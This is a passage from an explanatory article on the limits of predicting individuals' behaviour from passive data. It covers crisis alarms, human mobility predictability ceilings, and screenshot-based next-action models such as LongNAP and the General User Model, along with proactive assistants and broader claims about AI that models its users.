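When 1 alarm in 26 is correct, the benefit of responding to a correct alarm (B) has to be more than 25 times the harm or expense of responding to a false one (C). A text message with a helpline number would easily meet this condition if it occasionally helped. An advertiser looking for vulnerable moments could make the same calculation, with the expense of a wasted ad as C. *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages* describes a messaging system for alcohol use disorder that predicts lapses from one short daily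 survey and the phone's location, and responds with supportive messages.

If a response places almost no burden on staff or patients, though, a clinic could give it to everyone without a prediction. A weak alarm is most useful for responses that are too burdensome to give to all patients but acceptable to give to 25 people who do not need them for each one who does. A half-hour phone call might qualify. For the 1,035 alarms in the earlier example, the calls would take about 518 hours, or 13 hours for each person actually in crisis. A police visit or a forced hospital stay would not qualify, because it would seriously harm 25 people for each one it might protect.

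False alarms can do harm even when the response to them is mild, because staff who find nothing wrong 25 times may take the next alarm less seriously. *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth* cites research in which clinicians considered extra monitoring of suicide risk minimally burdensome, but notes that much of the related work tested a single risk estimate at one appointment rather than a stream of updates.

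Another possible harm is that clinicians will believe the data over the patient. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* discusses patients who reject conclusions drawn about them from such data. Epistemic injustice includes unfairly giving someone's word too little credit. If one of Cohen's alarms went off and the patient denied being about to relapse, the patient would usually be right. Patients who fear an unwanted response may also leave their phones at home, which would make the data less reliable.

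Who receives the alarm therefore matters. *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* describes plans for a system that would alert patients, their clinical team or both. A clinic could also use a weak alarm only to decide when to ask the patient a question. Suppose the question also catches 80% of crises and clears 90% of non-crises, and its errors are independent of the model's. Of the 40 real crises and 995 false alarms, 32 and about 100 would remain, so nearly 1 in 4 of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two steps together would miss 18 of the 50 crises, compared with 10 for the model alone, and would miss more if people in crisis denied it or did not reply.

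## The next place a person will go

Location is easier to study than mood or relapse because the phone records where a person went as well as the data used to predict it. Researchers can therefore check a forecast every hour without questionnaires. The best-known result is the "93% potential predictability" that *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) reported in the movements of mobile phone users. The headline of Northeastern University's press announcement, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), omitted "potential" and extended the finding from location to behaviour in general.

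### From phone towers to a ceiling of 93%

The researchers used three months of billing records from mobile phone companies. Each time a customer used the phone, the company recorded the nearest tower, and each tower served about 3 square kilometres on average. From about 10 million customers, the team chose 50,000 who had visited more than two towers and used their phones at least once every two hours on average. Even these customers typically had no recorded location for about 70% of hours, so the team estimated what each person's entropy would have been with a complete record. They checked this method on 100 people with hourly records and dropped the 5,000 customers with the most gaps.

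Entropy here is measured in bits, using log₂ instead of the natural logarithm, and accounts for the order of visits. Suppose Ben alternates every hour between home and a workshop. He spends half his time at each, so the entropy of his places, ignoring order, is 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. But his current place determines where he will be in an hour, so his entropy rate, the uncertainty about his next place given all the earlier ones, is 0.

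To estimate the entropy rate, the researchers used a method from data compression. For each hour i, it finds Λᵢ, the length of the shortest sequence of places starting at that hour that has not occurred earlier in the record. With n hours in total,

S ≈ log₂ n / (average of Λᵢ)

People with fixed habits repeat long sequences, which makes Λᵢ large and S small. In a complete 90-day record (2,160 hours), an average Λᵢ of 14 hours gives an entropy rate of about 0.8 bits, the typical value in the study. This equals the uncertainty of choosing among 2^0.8, or 1.74, equally likely places.

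Fano's inequality, a theorem from information theory, converts this uncertainty into a limit on prediction. Let Π be the share of hours that a predictor gets right and N the number of places. The uncertainty about the next place has two parts. One is whether the prediction is right, which contributes at most H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) bits. The other arises only when the prediction is wrong, and concerns which of the remaining N − 1 places is correct. That adds at most log₂(N − 1) bits in a share 1 − Π of hours. S cannot exceed the sum of the two parts, so the highest possible Π is the one that solves

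S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

For a person with S = 0.8 bits and N = 50 places, the ceiling is about 93%, because at Π = 0.926 the two parts are 0.38 and 0.42, which add up to 0.8. A predictor that was right 95% of the time would leave at most 0.57 bits of uncertainty, less than the 0.8 bits in this person's movements. The number of places makes little difference, since N = 22 gives 91% and N = 76 gives 93%. Doubling the entropy to 1.6 bits, however, lowers the ceiling for 50 places to 83%.

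The upper limit on predictability was close to 93% for most people and wasn't below 80% for anyone. It was about the same for people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres as for those who stayed within ten, which surprised the researchers more than the 93% figure itself.

The figure is therefore an upper limit on how often any method could name the right phone tower for the next hour. Song and colleagues did not build a predictor that reached it, and they describe explicit predictions as "beyond our goals here". The nearest thing in the paper is a timetable that assigns each person their most common tower for each hour of the week. It matched their location about 70% of the time, rising to 90% at night and dipping around lunch and in the early evening. The 70% is probably a little high for a forecast, because the researchers chose each tower from the same hours they scored and had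 few observations to choose from. Each hour of the week occurred only about 13 times in the three months, and a typical person had a location for about four of those.

### How much comes from staying put

Suppose Ana goes from home to the office, then to the gym, the supermarket and home again. She moves in four of the day's 24 hourly steps. The no-change baseline misses all four moves but is right for the other 20 steps, or 83%. A model that got those 20 right and also predicted two of the moves would score 92%. With 15-minute steps, the no-change baseline would be right for 92 of 96 steps, or 96%, so Ana would look more predictable even though her day was the same.

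Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, measured this effect with location data from 604 participants in the Copenhagen Networks Study, which gave smartphones to about 1,000 students. Using hourly steps and squares 1.7 km wide, to match the 2010 study, they found an upper limit on predictability of 95.5%. Guessing that people would stay where they were was right 88.3% of the time, so a better method could gain at most about seven percentage points.

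They then asked only where people go when they leave a place. They counted each stay once, however long it lasted, and defined places much more finely, by grouping points within five metres of each other. The ceiling fell to 71.1%. A Markov chain, which predicts the place that has most often followed the current one, was right 39.8% of the time. The ceiling tended to be lower for people who chose among more places (r = −0.26), but it was unrelated to how far they travelled. Of the Big Five traits, only extraversion was significantly associated with it, and extraverts were slightly harder to predict (r = −0.13).

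Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, analysed 454 students from the same project and found almost the same ceiling for the next place, 68%. Always guessing the person's most visited place was right about 30% of the time, and a Markov chain was right about 40% of the time. A regression that also used the time of day and day of the week stayed below 45%, and adding calls, texts and nearby Bluetooth devices hardly helped. Students may be unusually hard to predict because they change classrooms during the day and have no single workplace. But other datasets also show large gaps between the ceiling and actual accuracy. According to *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility*, theoretical ceilings range from 70% to 90%, while current models have reached only 10% to 15% on similar data.

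### Predictors that beat the ceiling

The ceiling on prediction accuracy can be wrong even though Fano's inequality is a theorem, because the entropy used to calculate it is estimated. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that the compression method usually overestimates entropy when records are short, which makes the ceiling too low. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues found in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) that neural networks exceeded the estimated ceiling when tested on GPS datasets that covered long periods. They argue that where people go depends on events much further back than the compression method can detect.

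Cuttone and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a Markov chain scored 91% against an estimated ceiling of 88%. That score is less impressive than it sounds because, by their description, the task was to predict which county-sized district in Côte d'Ivoire a person would be in at the end of the day, which mostly means knowing where the person lives.

The ceiling also applies only to methods that use just the sequence of past places. A predictor that adds the time of day or a calendar can exceed it, so the 71% for the next place is not a firm limit either. The simple predictors in Copenhagen, though, were so far below 71% that the exact value of the ceiling hardly matters for them.

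### Places the person has never been

Much of the difficulty in predicting a person's next place comes from first visits. In the Copenhagen data, 20% to 25% of moves were to a place the student had not visited before. Students kept finding about four new places a week, although Cuttone and colleagues had expected them to run out. After a year, students had visited nearly 200 places on average, and about 70% of a student's places appeared in the record only once.

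A model that chooses among places already in a person's history gets every first visit wrong, so in this group it could be right at most 75% to 80% of the time. The calculation with Fano's inequality does not reflect this limit, because N counts every place in the full record, including places the person had not yet visited at the time of the prediction.

The researchers also tried to predict whether the next stop would be new, without predicting which place it would be. Their best model identified 65% of first visits, but only 30% of the moves it flagged were first visits, compared with 20% to 25% of moves picked at random. The current location was the most useful single predictor, perhaps because people often go to new places from certain locations, such as a central station.

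More powerful models have the same weakness. *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets* (Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2022) tested neural networks on five public datasets, three of check-ins on social apps and two of taxi journeys. A prediction counted as correct if the true location was among the model's top five guesses. The networks scored at least 90% on routes that closely matched their training data and at most 5% on unfamiliar ones, where a simple Markov chain did better. Re-ranking the guesses using general patterns of human travel nearly doubled accuracy on unfamiliar routes in the best case, which would still leave it at no more than about 10%.

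Predicting that a person will repeat their habits is legitimate, and it may be enough for a navigation app that suggests the route home. But prediction accuracy averaged over all trips mostly measures how many of those trips were routine.

### When everyone's routine changes

One remedy is to use other people's movements. Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues (2025), in *Mixing individual and collective behaviors to predict out-of-routine mobility*, compared three models on phone data from five American cities. The first used only the person's own past moves, and the second used everyone's moves from the same starting point. The third combined them:

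prediction = (1 − E) × own history + E × everyone's history

Here E is the normalised entropy of the person's past choices from their current location. If Ana always goes home from the gym, E is 0 and the model relies on her history alone. If she has never gone anywhere from her current location before, the researchers set E to 1 and the model relies on other people's movements instead.

They trained the models on each person's earlier days and tested them on later ones. They then tested models trained on movements before 11 March 2020 against data from the pandemic. The table shows how often the true destination was among a model's top five guesses, averaged over the five cities. Each destination is a rectangle of about 1.2 by 0.6 km. "Routine" days shared at least 80% of their sequence of places with a day in the training data, and "unusual" days shared at most 20%.

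| Model | All days before the pandemic | Routine days | Unusual days | March–April 2020 | July–August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | 60% | 98% | 6% | 43% | 24% |
| Everyone's history | 57% | 82% | 42% | 58% | 54% |
| Both | 69% | 92% | 36% | 66% | 58% |

The model of the individual lost 44% of its accuracy between the first and last months of the pandemic test. The crowd model lost 4.5% according to the paper's text, although the monthly figures imply about 7%. On unusual days, the crowd model was also about seven times as accurate as predictions from the person's own history. But it makes the same five guesses for everyone who leaves from the same rectangle, so its accuracy comes from general patterns of movement in the city rather than information about the individual.

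Disruption does not always make people's movements harder to predict. Cuttone and colleagues cite a study of Haiti after the 2010 earthquake in which the ceiling was still 85%. *A Foundational Individual Mobility Prediction Model based on Open-Source Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model trained further on travel records. During special events and incidents, the model lost only about 3% of its accuracy at predicting where Hong Kong transit passengers would start a trip, and it predicted their destinations slightly better than on ordinary days. Short disruptions may leave many destinations unchanged, since a commuter whose train is delayed still goes home, whereas the pandemic removed many usual destinations for months.

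### Language models as location predictors

Other researchers use language models without training them on travel data. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey, lists several such systems, which take a person's recent stops as text and predict the next one. The researchers hope that general knowledge about how people live can make up for a short record of a person's movements.

*What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) tested next-stop predictions for 1,000 residents of Shenzhen. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received each person's stops before 2 p.m. on one day, along with stops from up to six earlier days, and ranked 100 candidate places for the next stop. Its first choice was right 5.6% of the time without any earlier days and 18.5% of the time with all six. A simple rule that ranked places by how often and how recently the person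 had visited them was right 33% of the time.

Adding the person's age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference to the model's accuracy. The model did use these details, since replacing them with another person's lowered its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points.

The comparison with the simple rule depends heavily on which wrong answers are in the list. In the main test, these were the 99 places nearest to the person, so the true destination was usually the farthest of the 100. GPT-5.5 tended to favour nearby places, which lowered its score. In another test, the wrong answers were popular places across the city, most of them far away.

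| Wrong answers in the list | GPT-5.5 | Visit-history rule | Always the nearest | Always the farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest places | 22% | 32% | 2% | 62% |
| Popular places | 64% | 44% | 65% | 0.2% |

The first two columns cover 300 people, and the last two cover all 1,979. When the alternatives were popular places, the language model beat the visit-history rule, but so did always choosing the nearest place, which requires no information about the person. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also relied on distance, which hurt them with the first list and helped them with the second. Neither list resembles the choice a real forecaster faces, so a high score can reflect how the researchers built the list.

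First visits were again the hardest to predict. They made up 44.7% of the destinations, partly because a place counted as new if the person had not been there in the previous six days. GPT-5.5 picked the correct place for 0.4% of them, below the 1% expected from guessing. The researchers had replaced place names with codes and general categories to protect privacy, so the model could not use information about Shenzhen from its training. A stronger model would probably make better use of the visit history, and should at least match a rule that counts visits, but it would still need another source for places not in that history. Cuttone and colleagues suggest email, social media, calendars and class schedules, where the destination may appear before the first visit.

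## The next action on a person's screen

A person's emails, calendar and messages all appear on their screen, so screenshots record plans as well as habits. Like location logs, screenshots also show what the person did next, so researchers don't need questionnaires to find that out. Overlapping teams led from Stanford University built two systems that use screenshots. The General User Model generates statements about a person, while LongNAP predicts what the person will do over the next couple of minutes.

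### Statements with a confidence attached

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that captures the screen whenever its user types or moves the mouse. One AI model transcribes the screen and describes what the user is doing. A second model turns these descriptions into statements about the user, each with a confidence score of up to 1.0. If a wedding invitation is on the screen, the statement that the user is invited to a wedding gets 1.0, while the guess that the user needs to buy or rent a suit might get 0.4.

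For each new statement, the software searches for related older ones, and the model revises them using the new evidence. In one example, the model had recorded with a confidence of 6 that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After the user messaged a recipe to a colleague during a meeting, the model changed the statement to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10. Each statement also has a decay score, so "is a Ph.D. student" stays relevant for longer than "is debugging a memory leak".

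The researchers first tested the system on email. Eighteen people, most from one academic institution, each supplied their last 200 emails and judged 30 statements, ten from each of three versions of the system. They judged 76% of the full system's statements accurate. The version without retrieval (73%) and the version without retrieval or revision (74%) did about as well, but participants preferred the full system's statements when they compared them side by side. In a second test, five people ran the software on their own computers for five days and judged 79% of its statements accurate.

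The researchers also tested calibration, meaning whether statements with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for an accurate statement, 0 for an inaccurate one). Lower scores are better. A simple baseline gives every statement the same confidence, equal to the share of statements that are accurate. If that share is a, its Brier score is a × (1 − a).

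| Test | Judged accurate | Brier score of the system | Brier score of one fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, 18 people | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Screens, 5 people | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Shaikh and colleagues describe the system as calibrated in both tests, but its confidences were barely more informative than a fixed 76% on emails and worse than a fixed 79% on screens. Even a fixed 50% would score 0.25, better than the system's 0.28 on screens, although the margin of error on the 0.28 includes 0.25. The fixed 76% and 79% have a slight advantage because they are the shares of statements judged accurate, which were known only after each test. Most of the system's error came from giving true statements low confidence, which the researchers consider safer than giving false ones high confidence. In the email test, every statement with a confidence of 10 was judged accurate, so an application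 could reasonably rely on those.

As with Priva-See, participants did not rate statements written about someone else as a control, so the Barnum effect may have raised the ratings. Some statements that participants marked correct would fit almost anyone, such as that the person values their privacy or knows that investments can lose money. Others, such as a person's field of research, could hardly be lucky guesses.

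*Behavior Latticing* (2026) tested the General User Model again with nine new participants, who rated statements from −3 to +3 for accuracy and for depth, meaning how far they revealed something important about the person. The General User Model's statements averaged 1.72 for accuracy but −0.37 for depth. One of them was that a participant used a particular timer website during work sessions. The paper's own system, which links observations from several days to infer motives, scored 1.30 for accuracy and 1.17 for depth. Much of the General User Model's accuracy therefore seems to come from reading facts off the screen. It can also misread those facts, as in the email test, where it mistook the subject of a phishing message for a participant's own interest.

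### How LongNAP makes a prediction

Researchers can check a prediction of a person's next action against what the person did, but they rely on the participant's opinion to decide whether a statement like "is unhappy with their job" is accurate. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, March 2026) addresses next-action prediction and introduces LongNAP.

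The data came from an earlier project that had collected about 170 million phone screenshots from 257 American adults. The researchers chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day between 16 March and 12 April 2021. Their 1.9 million screenshots cover 1,837 hours of use. An AI model captioned the screenshots, producing 359,219 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds. LongNAP predicts the next eight actions from the previous 16, or roughly two minutes of activity from the four minutes before it.

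LongNAP is built on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and works in two stages. Suppose a researcher has just opened an email with reviews of her paper. In the first stage ("reasoning to retrieve"), the model writes a brief guess, for example that she may revise the paper. The software uses this guess to search a memory of earlier observations and the model's notes about them. It might find notes about her habit of putting off writing and her use of Slack, a messaging app, to divide work among her coauthors. In the second stage ("reasoning to predict"), the model uses these notes to revise its guess and lists eight predicted actions, such as checking which experiments have finished and then messaging the coauthors.

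The search strongly favours recent notes. It multiplies each note's relevance by e^(−0.5 × age in days), so a week-old note keeps 3% of its original score. The model can still use older notes when they match the situation much better than newer ones.

Training needs no human labels because the person's later actions show how good each prediction was. At each point in the training data, the model writes four complete predictions. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash compares each one with the captions of what happened next and scores it from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). Training then makes predictions like those that scored above the average of the four more likely, and those like the ones below it less likely. If the four score 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so training reinforces the first and discourages the last two. The notes behind the best prediction go into the memory. During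 training, the search queries shrank to about ten tokens, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube".

### Results for later weeks and new people

In the main experiment, a later-time test, the researchers trained a separate model on each person's first two weeks of data, used the third week to choose the best version, and tested it on the fourth. They also ran a new-person test, training one model on ten people, using five others to choose the best version, and testing it on the remaining five. The table shows the average similarity score.

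| Method | Later week, 20 people | New people, 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, given the recent actions | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, trained to reproduce the person's or other people's actions | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, given recent actions and relevant earlier ones | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 | 0.26 |

LongNAP's lead over the best prompted model shrank from 0.11 to about 0.03 on new people, and it had no lead for two of the five. This test was still easier than predicting for a new user on the first day, because LongNAP could build and search a memory of each new person's earlier actions. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from adjusting the model's weights to one individual.

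Removing either stage lowered average scores in a test on five people, from 0.38 to 0.30 without the written reasoning and to 0.32 without the memory search. But for two of the five, removing the search made almost no difference.

An average similarity of 0.38 is hard to interpret, so the researchers also counted how many predictions scored at least 0.5, which they describe as well aligned with what the person did. Predictions above that threshold usually have the right activity but some wrong details, though lower-scoring ones can still be partly right. In one example, a person was switching between a cricket match and a dashboard of experiment results. The prediction included the match and the full-screen button but missed every switch to the dashboard, and it scored 0.42, slightly above LongNAP's average.

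By this standard, 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions were well aligned. To measure the model's confidence, the researchers generated 20 predictions for each moment and checked how similar they were. In the tenth of cases where the predictions agreed most, 25.9% were well aligned. An assistant that acted only in those cases would still be wrong about three times in four, and it would miss about 85% of the moments that LongNAP predicts well.

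The success rate rose to 36.3% when any of the 20 predictions could count. If each prediction had an independent 17.1% chance of success, at least one of the 20 would succeed 98% of the time. The actual rate is much lower because LongNAP's successes are concentrated in certain moments. In nearly two thirds of cases, none of the 20 predictions succeeded, so choosing better among them would not have helped.

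### Captions and scores from language models

Language models produced both the captions and the scores, so errors in either affect the results. The researchers checked the captioning method on three ten-minute recordings of an author's computer use, comparing the captions with descriptions that people had corrected by hand. The captions scored 0.70 when the captioning model had keyboard and mouse data, which the phone records lacked, and 0.60 when it did not.

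If the phone captions' accuracy is about 0.60, even a forecaster who knew exactly what a person would do next would score only about 0.60 against them, so 0.38 is better than it looks. But a model can also raise its score without predicting the person any better, by learning patterns in the captions, such as which details they usually include. This is unlikely to explain most of LongNAP's lead, because the Qwen model trained to reproduce the same captions reached only 0.21.

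Gemini 3.0 Flash gave the scores both in training and in the final test, so LongNAP had thousands of chances to learn what this judge rewards, while the other methods had none. To check for this possible advantage, two of the authors compared predictions by hand without using the judge's scores. LongNAP's prediction won 79% of its comparisons, while the best prompted model won 59%. This supports the ranking of the methods but does not confirm the 17.1%, which depends on the judge's cut-off.

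Today's strongest models might score higher than these results. LongNAP's base model is small, and the researchers ran out of budget while its scores on the third week were still rising. The strongest prompted model in the comparison was Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had done marginally better than the more expensive Gemini Pro in early trials, and stronger models have come out since. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, a 2025 study of online shoppers, also found that training on behaviour helps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a shopper's next action 11.7% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on shopping records reached 17.3%. The 17.3% is close to LongNAP's score only by coincidence, since the shopping study scored single actions.

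### The missing no-change guess

Shaikh and colleagues did not compare LongNAP with the no-change baseline, so it is unknown whether LongNAP would beat it, or by how much. Here, that baseline would predict that the person will repeat their last eight actions. This could be a strong guess on a phone, because someone who has been scrolling through a feed for four minutes will often still be scrolling two minutes later. In another of the paper's examples, a person looking for a home clicked on eight price markers in a row on a map. A constructed answer listing eight such clicks, some with the wrong price, scored 0.78.

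*NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 800 hours of video from camera glasses worn by one volunteer over 126 days, and added a week of recordings from six other people. AI models turned the video into written descriptions of events, and other models used 50 consecutive events to predict the next one or the next ten. The study scored predictions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, so its scores are not comparable with LongNAP's.

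| Method | Next event | Next ten events |
|---|---|---|
| Best large model (Gemini 4 for one event, GPT-5.6 for ten) | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Repeating the latest events | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Repetition scored more than half as high as the best model for one event and about two thirds as high for ten, where it beat the smallest model. The true gap is probably smaller than the table suggests, because only the best of each AI model's three tries counted. Still, the large models clearly beat repetition, and scores rose with model size. LongNAP might also beat repetition, since it was trained on each person and these models were not.

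Meng and colleagues also asked people to make predictions for 24 moments. Four observers averaged 0.28, and the volunteer who had worn the glasses scored between 0.34 and 0.37, about the same as the strongest models. With so few moments and only one volunteer, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that part of the remaining error doesn't come from knowing too little about the person. Meng and colleagues describe someone who twice broke off a discussion about crafts, first to handle a nearby object and then to look at flowers on a shelf. An incoming message can interrupt someone using a phone in the same way, and their next action then depends on what somebody else decided to send.

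Most of the improvement from a longer history came from the first 100 events, although the researchers tried up to about 30,000. Predictions of what a person would say became worse with very long histories, because the model replaced specific sentences with safe summaries such as "I keep discussing". It could infer the general activity from the history but not the next sentence.

### Why some people are easier to predict

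LongNAP's scores for the 20 phone users ranged from 0.30 to 0.46. The two highest were for people whom the prompted Gemini model also predicted unusually well, scoring 0.41 and 0.42, compared with 0.22 to 0.29 for everyone else. One of the two used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, so a model needed little personal history to predict that the next tap would be "Next" or "Continue". Training on that person's data raised the score by only 0.04.

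A varied routine can also be predictable once a model has learned it. Another participant looked at houses during the day and switched between social media apps at night. LongNAP scored 0.39 for this person, compared with 0.24 for Gemini, one of the largest gains in the study. LongNAP's lowest score was 0.30, for a participant on whom it beat Gemini by only 0.04, so a month of data does not reveal useful habits in everyone.

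Because of these differences, the average may not apply to a particular user. They also limit the new-person test, because five people are too few to cover such a range. Predictions of movement have a similar weakness, since they are accurate mainly for routine trips.

### Assistants that watch the screen

*Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026), a survey of systems that act before their users ask, argues that these systems have to decide when to act and whether acting is appropriate, as well as make predictions. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into when to help and how to help. The researchers collected over 500 hours of computer use, mostly from students, and marked the moments when people turned to an AI model.

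Those moments came in bursts. The researchers measured this as

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. B is −1 for perfectly regular requests, 0 for randomly timed ones and close to 1 for requests that cluster together. It was 0.79 for the real users but only 0.17 when a language model simulated their choices. Tests with simulated users can therefore misjudge an assistant's timing.

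Recognising that someone needs help is difficult. *GUIDE* (2026) used screen recordings of people thinking aloud to test AI models. The models identified a user's state, such as exploring or confused, with 44.6% accuracy, and predicted whether the user needed help, and what kind, with 55.0% accuracy. Both figures improved when the models received structured information about the user's context.

Coco, a November system, learns this judgement from each user's reactions. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it continuously watches the desktop and repeatedly decides whether to offer help, but does not forecast the next action. For long-term memory, it uses the General User Model's method of writing and revising statements. When a user rejects a suggestion, the model writes a corrected decision for that moment. It also looks back for moments when it offered no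 help and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI model for help. Coco learns from these examples by rewriting its own instructions or adjusting its weights. The model that watches the screen can run on a single consumer graphics card, so the screenshots can stay on the user's machine.

Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a success, and a thumbs-down or a suggestion dismissed unopened as a false alarm. A request for help when Coco had made no suggestion counted as a missed opportunity. They combined these counts into an F1 score, which reflects both the share of suggestions that succeeded and the share of needs that Coco met. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, six of the ten users received no suggestion they found helpful.

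The same F1 score can result from very different acceptance rates. Ten successes, ten false alarms and nine missed opportunities give an F1 of 0.51, with 50% of suggestions accepted. Ten successes, two false alarms and 17 missed opportunities give the same F1, with 83% accepted. The score would also rise if people asked for help less often as the week went on. A comparison group using a version of Coco that did not learn could have ruled this out.

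In a separate test with simulated users, learning raised the F1 score of the model used in the week-long study from 0.19 to 0.48. It also raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 25%, mainly because the original model had rarely offered help.

Studies of other assistants recorded users' responses more directly. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) found that users accepted 36.4% of a browser assistant's search suggestions. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) studied a coding assistant that offered unprompted suggestions over five days. In that study, 66% of participants said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster, and 60% said it made tasks easier. These figures reflect participants' impressions, not measured times. The five users of Gumbo, the General User Model's assistant, rated 25% of its suggestions as strong or excellent. Another 21% were on the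 right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out.

### Whether a useful suggestion needs a correct prediction

Some kinds of help depend on predicting the next action correctly. In a LongNAP demonstration called SleepWalk, a separate AI agent carries out the actions LongNAP predicts. If a prediction is wrong, the agent does something the user did not want, so even 25.9% accuracy would be far too low for sending messages or buying things.

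A correct prediction may be useless for an assistant that only offers suggestions. Gumbo's users complained that it sometimes suggested things they were already finishing. Shaikh and colleagues point out that an accurate model of someone who habitually procrastinates would help that person procrastinate. The easiest actions to predict are often routine ones, like tapping "Next" in a survey, which take the user no effort to decide on.

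A suggestion can also be useful without any forecast. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) describes a system that watches a screen recording and recommends a better way of working just after a task ends. One of Gumbo's users had put off listening to a podcast an advisor had recommended. Gumbo produced an outline linking the podcast to the user's research. The user called the connections "total garbage" but listened to the podcast and then worked for hours. Nothing in the user's recent behaviour suggested they were about to do either.

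What matters for a suggestion is the chance that it will be useful, P. Gumbo weighs this against the benefit of a useful suggestion (B), the cost of an unwanted interruption (C) and the cost of failing to offer help that the user needed (M). It interrupts if

P × B − (1 − P) × C > −P × M

which is the same as P > C / (B + C + M). This is the rule for acting on a weak crisis alarm with an added cost for staying silent. If a useful suggestion is worth four times the cost of an interruption, and a missed one costs as much as an interruption, the threshold is 1/6, or 17%. But Gumbo's language model estimates all four numbers itself, and the rule let through so many suggestions that the researchers had to limit them to one a minute.

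Acceptance is an imperfect measure of usefulness too. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) warns designers against treating every accepted suggestion as evidence of benefit. *Behavior Latticing* illustrates the difference with an experiment where 12 people rated 140 actions an AI agent could take for them. Actions based on inferred motives and those based only on the current task scored the same for immediate usefulness, 4.87 out of 7. But the actions based on motives scored higher for meeting the person's underlying needs, 4.60 versus 3.84.

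Good suggestions may make forecasts of behaviour less accurate, because they change what people do. In the browser study, people wrote longer search queries after the assistant was switched on, averaging 4.1 terms instead of 3.5, and needed 5.2 queries per session instead of 6.8. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have happened anyway. If the assistant did cause the change, part of its usefulness came from altering habits that a model trained on the week before would have predicted to continue.

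## What forecasts of AI that models its users assume

Some forecasts about personal AI go far beyond the next two minutes on a screen. In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that algorithms with enough data could come to know people better than they know themselves, and that people would then have good reason to let them choose a partner or cast a vote. He condensed the argument into a formula at the World Economic Forum in 2020:

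B × C × D = AHH

B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power, D for data and AHH for the "ability to hack humans". Because AHH is the product of the other three, progress in any one of them should increase it.

Part of Harari's evidence is the 2015 Facebook study, in which a model's predictions matched people's answers to personality questionnaires more closely than their spouses' ratings did. But because those answers are people's own descriptions of themselves, matching them can't show that a model is more accurate about people than they are about themselves. The study's tests on outcomes such as substance use address that claim more directly.

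Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that technology companies collect more behavioural data than their services need and turn it into predictions that they sell to other businesses. It argues that competition then pushes these companies to shape people's behaviour, because that is the surest way to predict it. Weak predictions from passive records do not refute this argument, since a company that can steer people has less need to predict what they would otherwise have done.

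AI companies describe the same prospect as a benefit. In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "AI systems that get to know you over your life". He later described an ideal assistant as a small reasoning model that draws on a trillion tokens covering a person's whole life. Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) promises a system that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". These statements are mainly about usefulness, and an assistant can make useful suggestions without making accurate forecasts.

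The best-known sceptics study life outcomes such as school grades, eviction and reoffending. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that software that predicts individuals' futures often fails, and that chance events and other limits will remain even as the technology improves. They treat progress in generative AI as a separate question. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, including the sociologist Matthew Salganik, advise decision-makers to expect that life outcomes may stay hard to predict despite more data and better algorithms.

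The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because an assistant could anticipate tomorrow's errands even if sociologists are right to doubt forecasts six years ahead. But the strong forecast also assumes that larger models will extract more from the same signals, that more data about each person will remove the remaining error, and that being able to predict people makes it possible to influence them.

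### Language models reading phone data

The student study by Feng and colleagues also compared how well different types of model forecast a student's category, from normal to severe. It scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four categories, which gives the rare severe weeks as much weight as the common normal ones.

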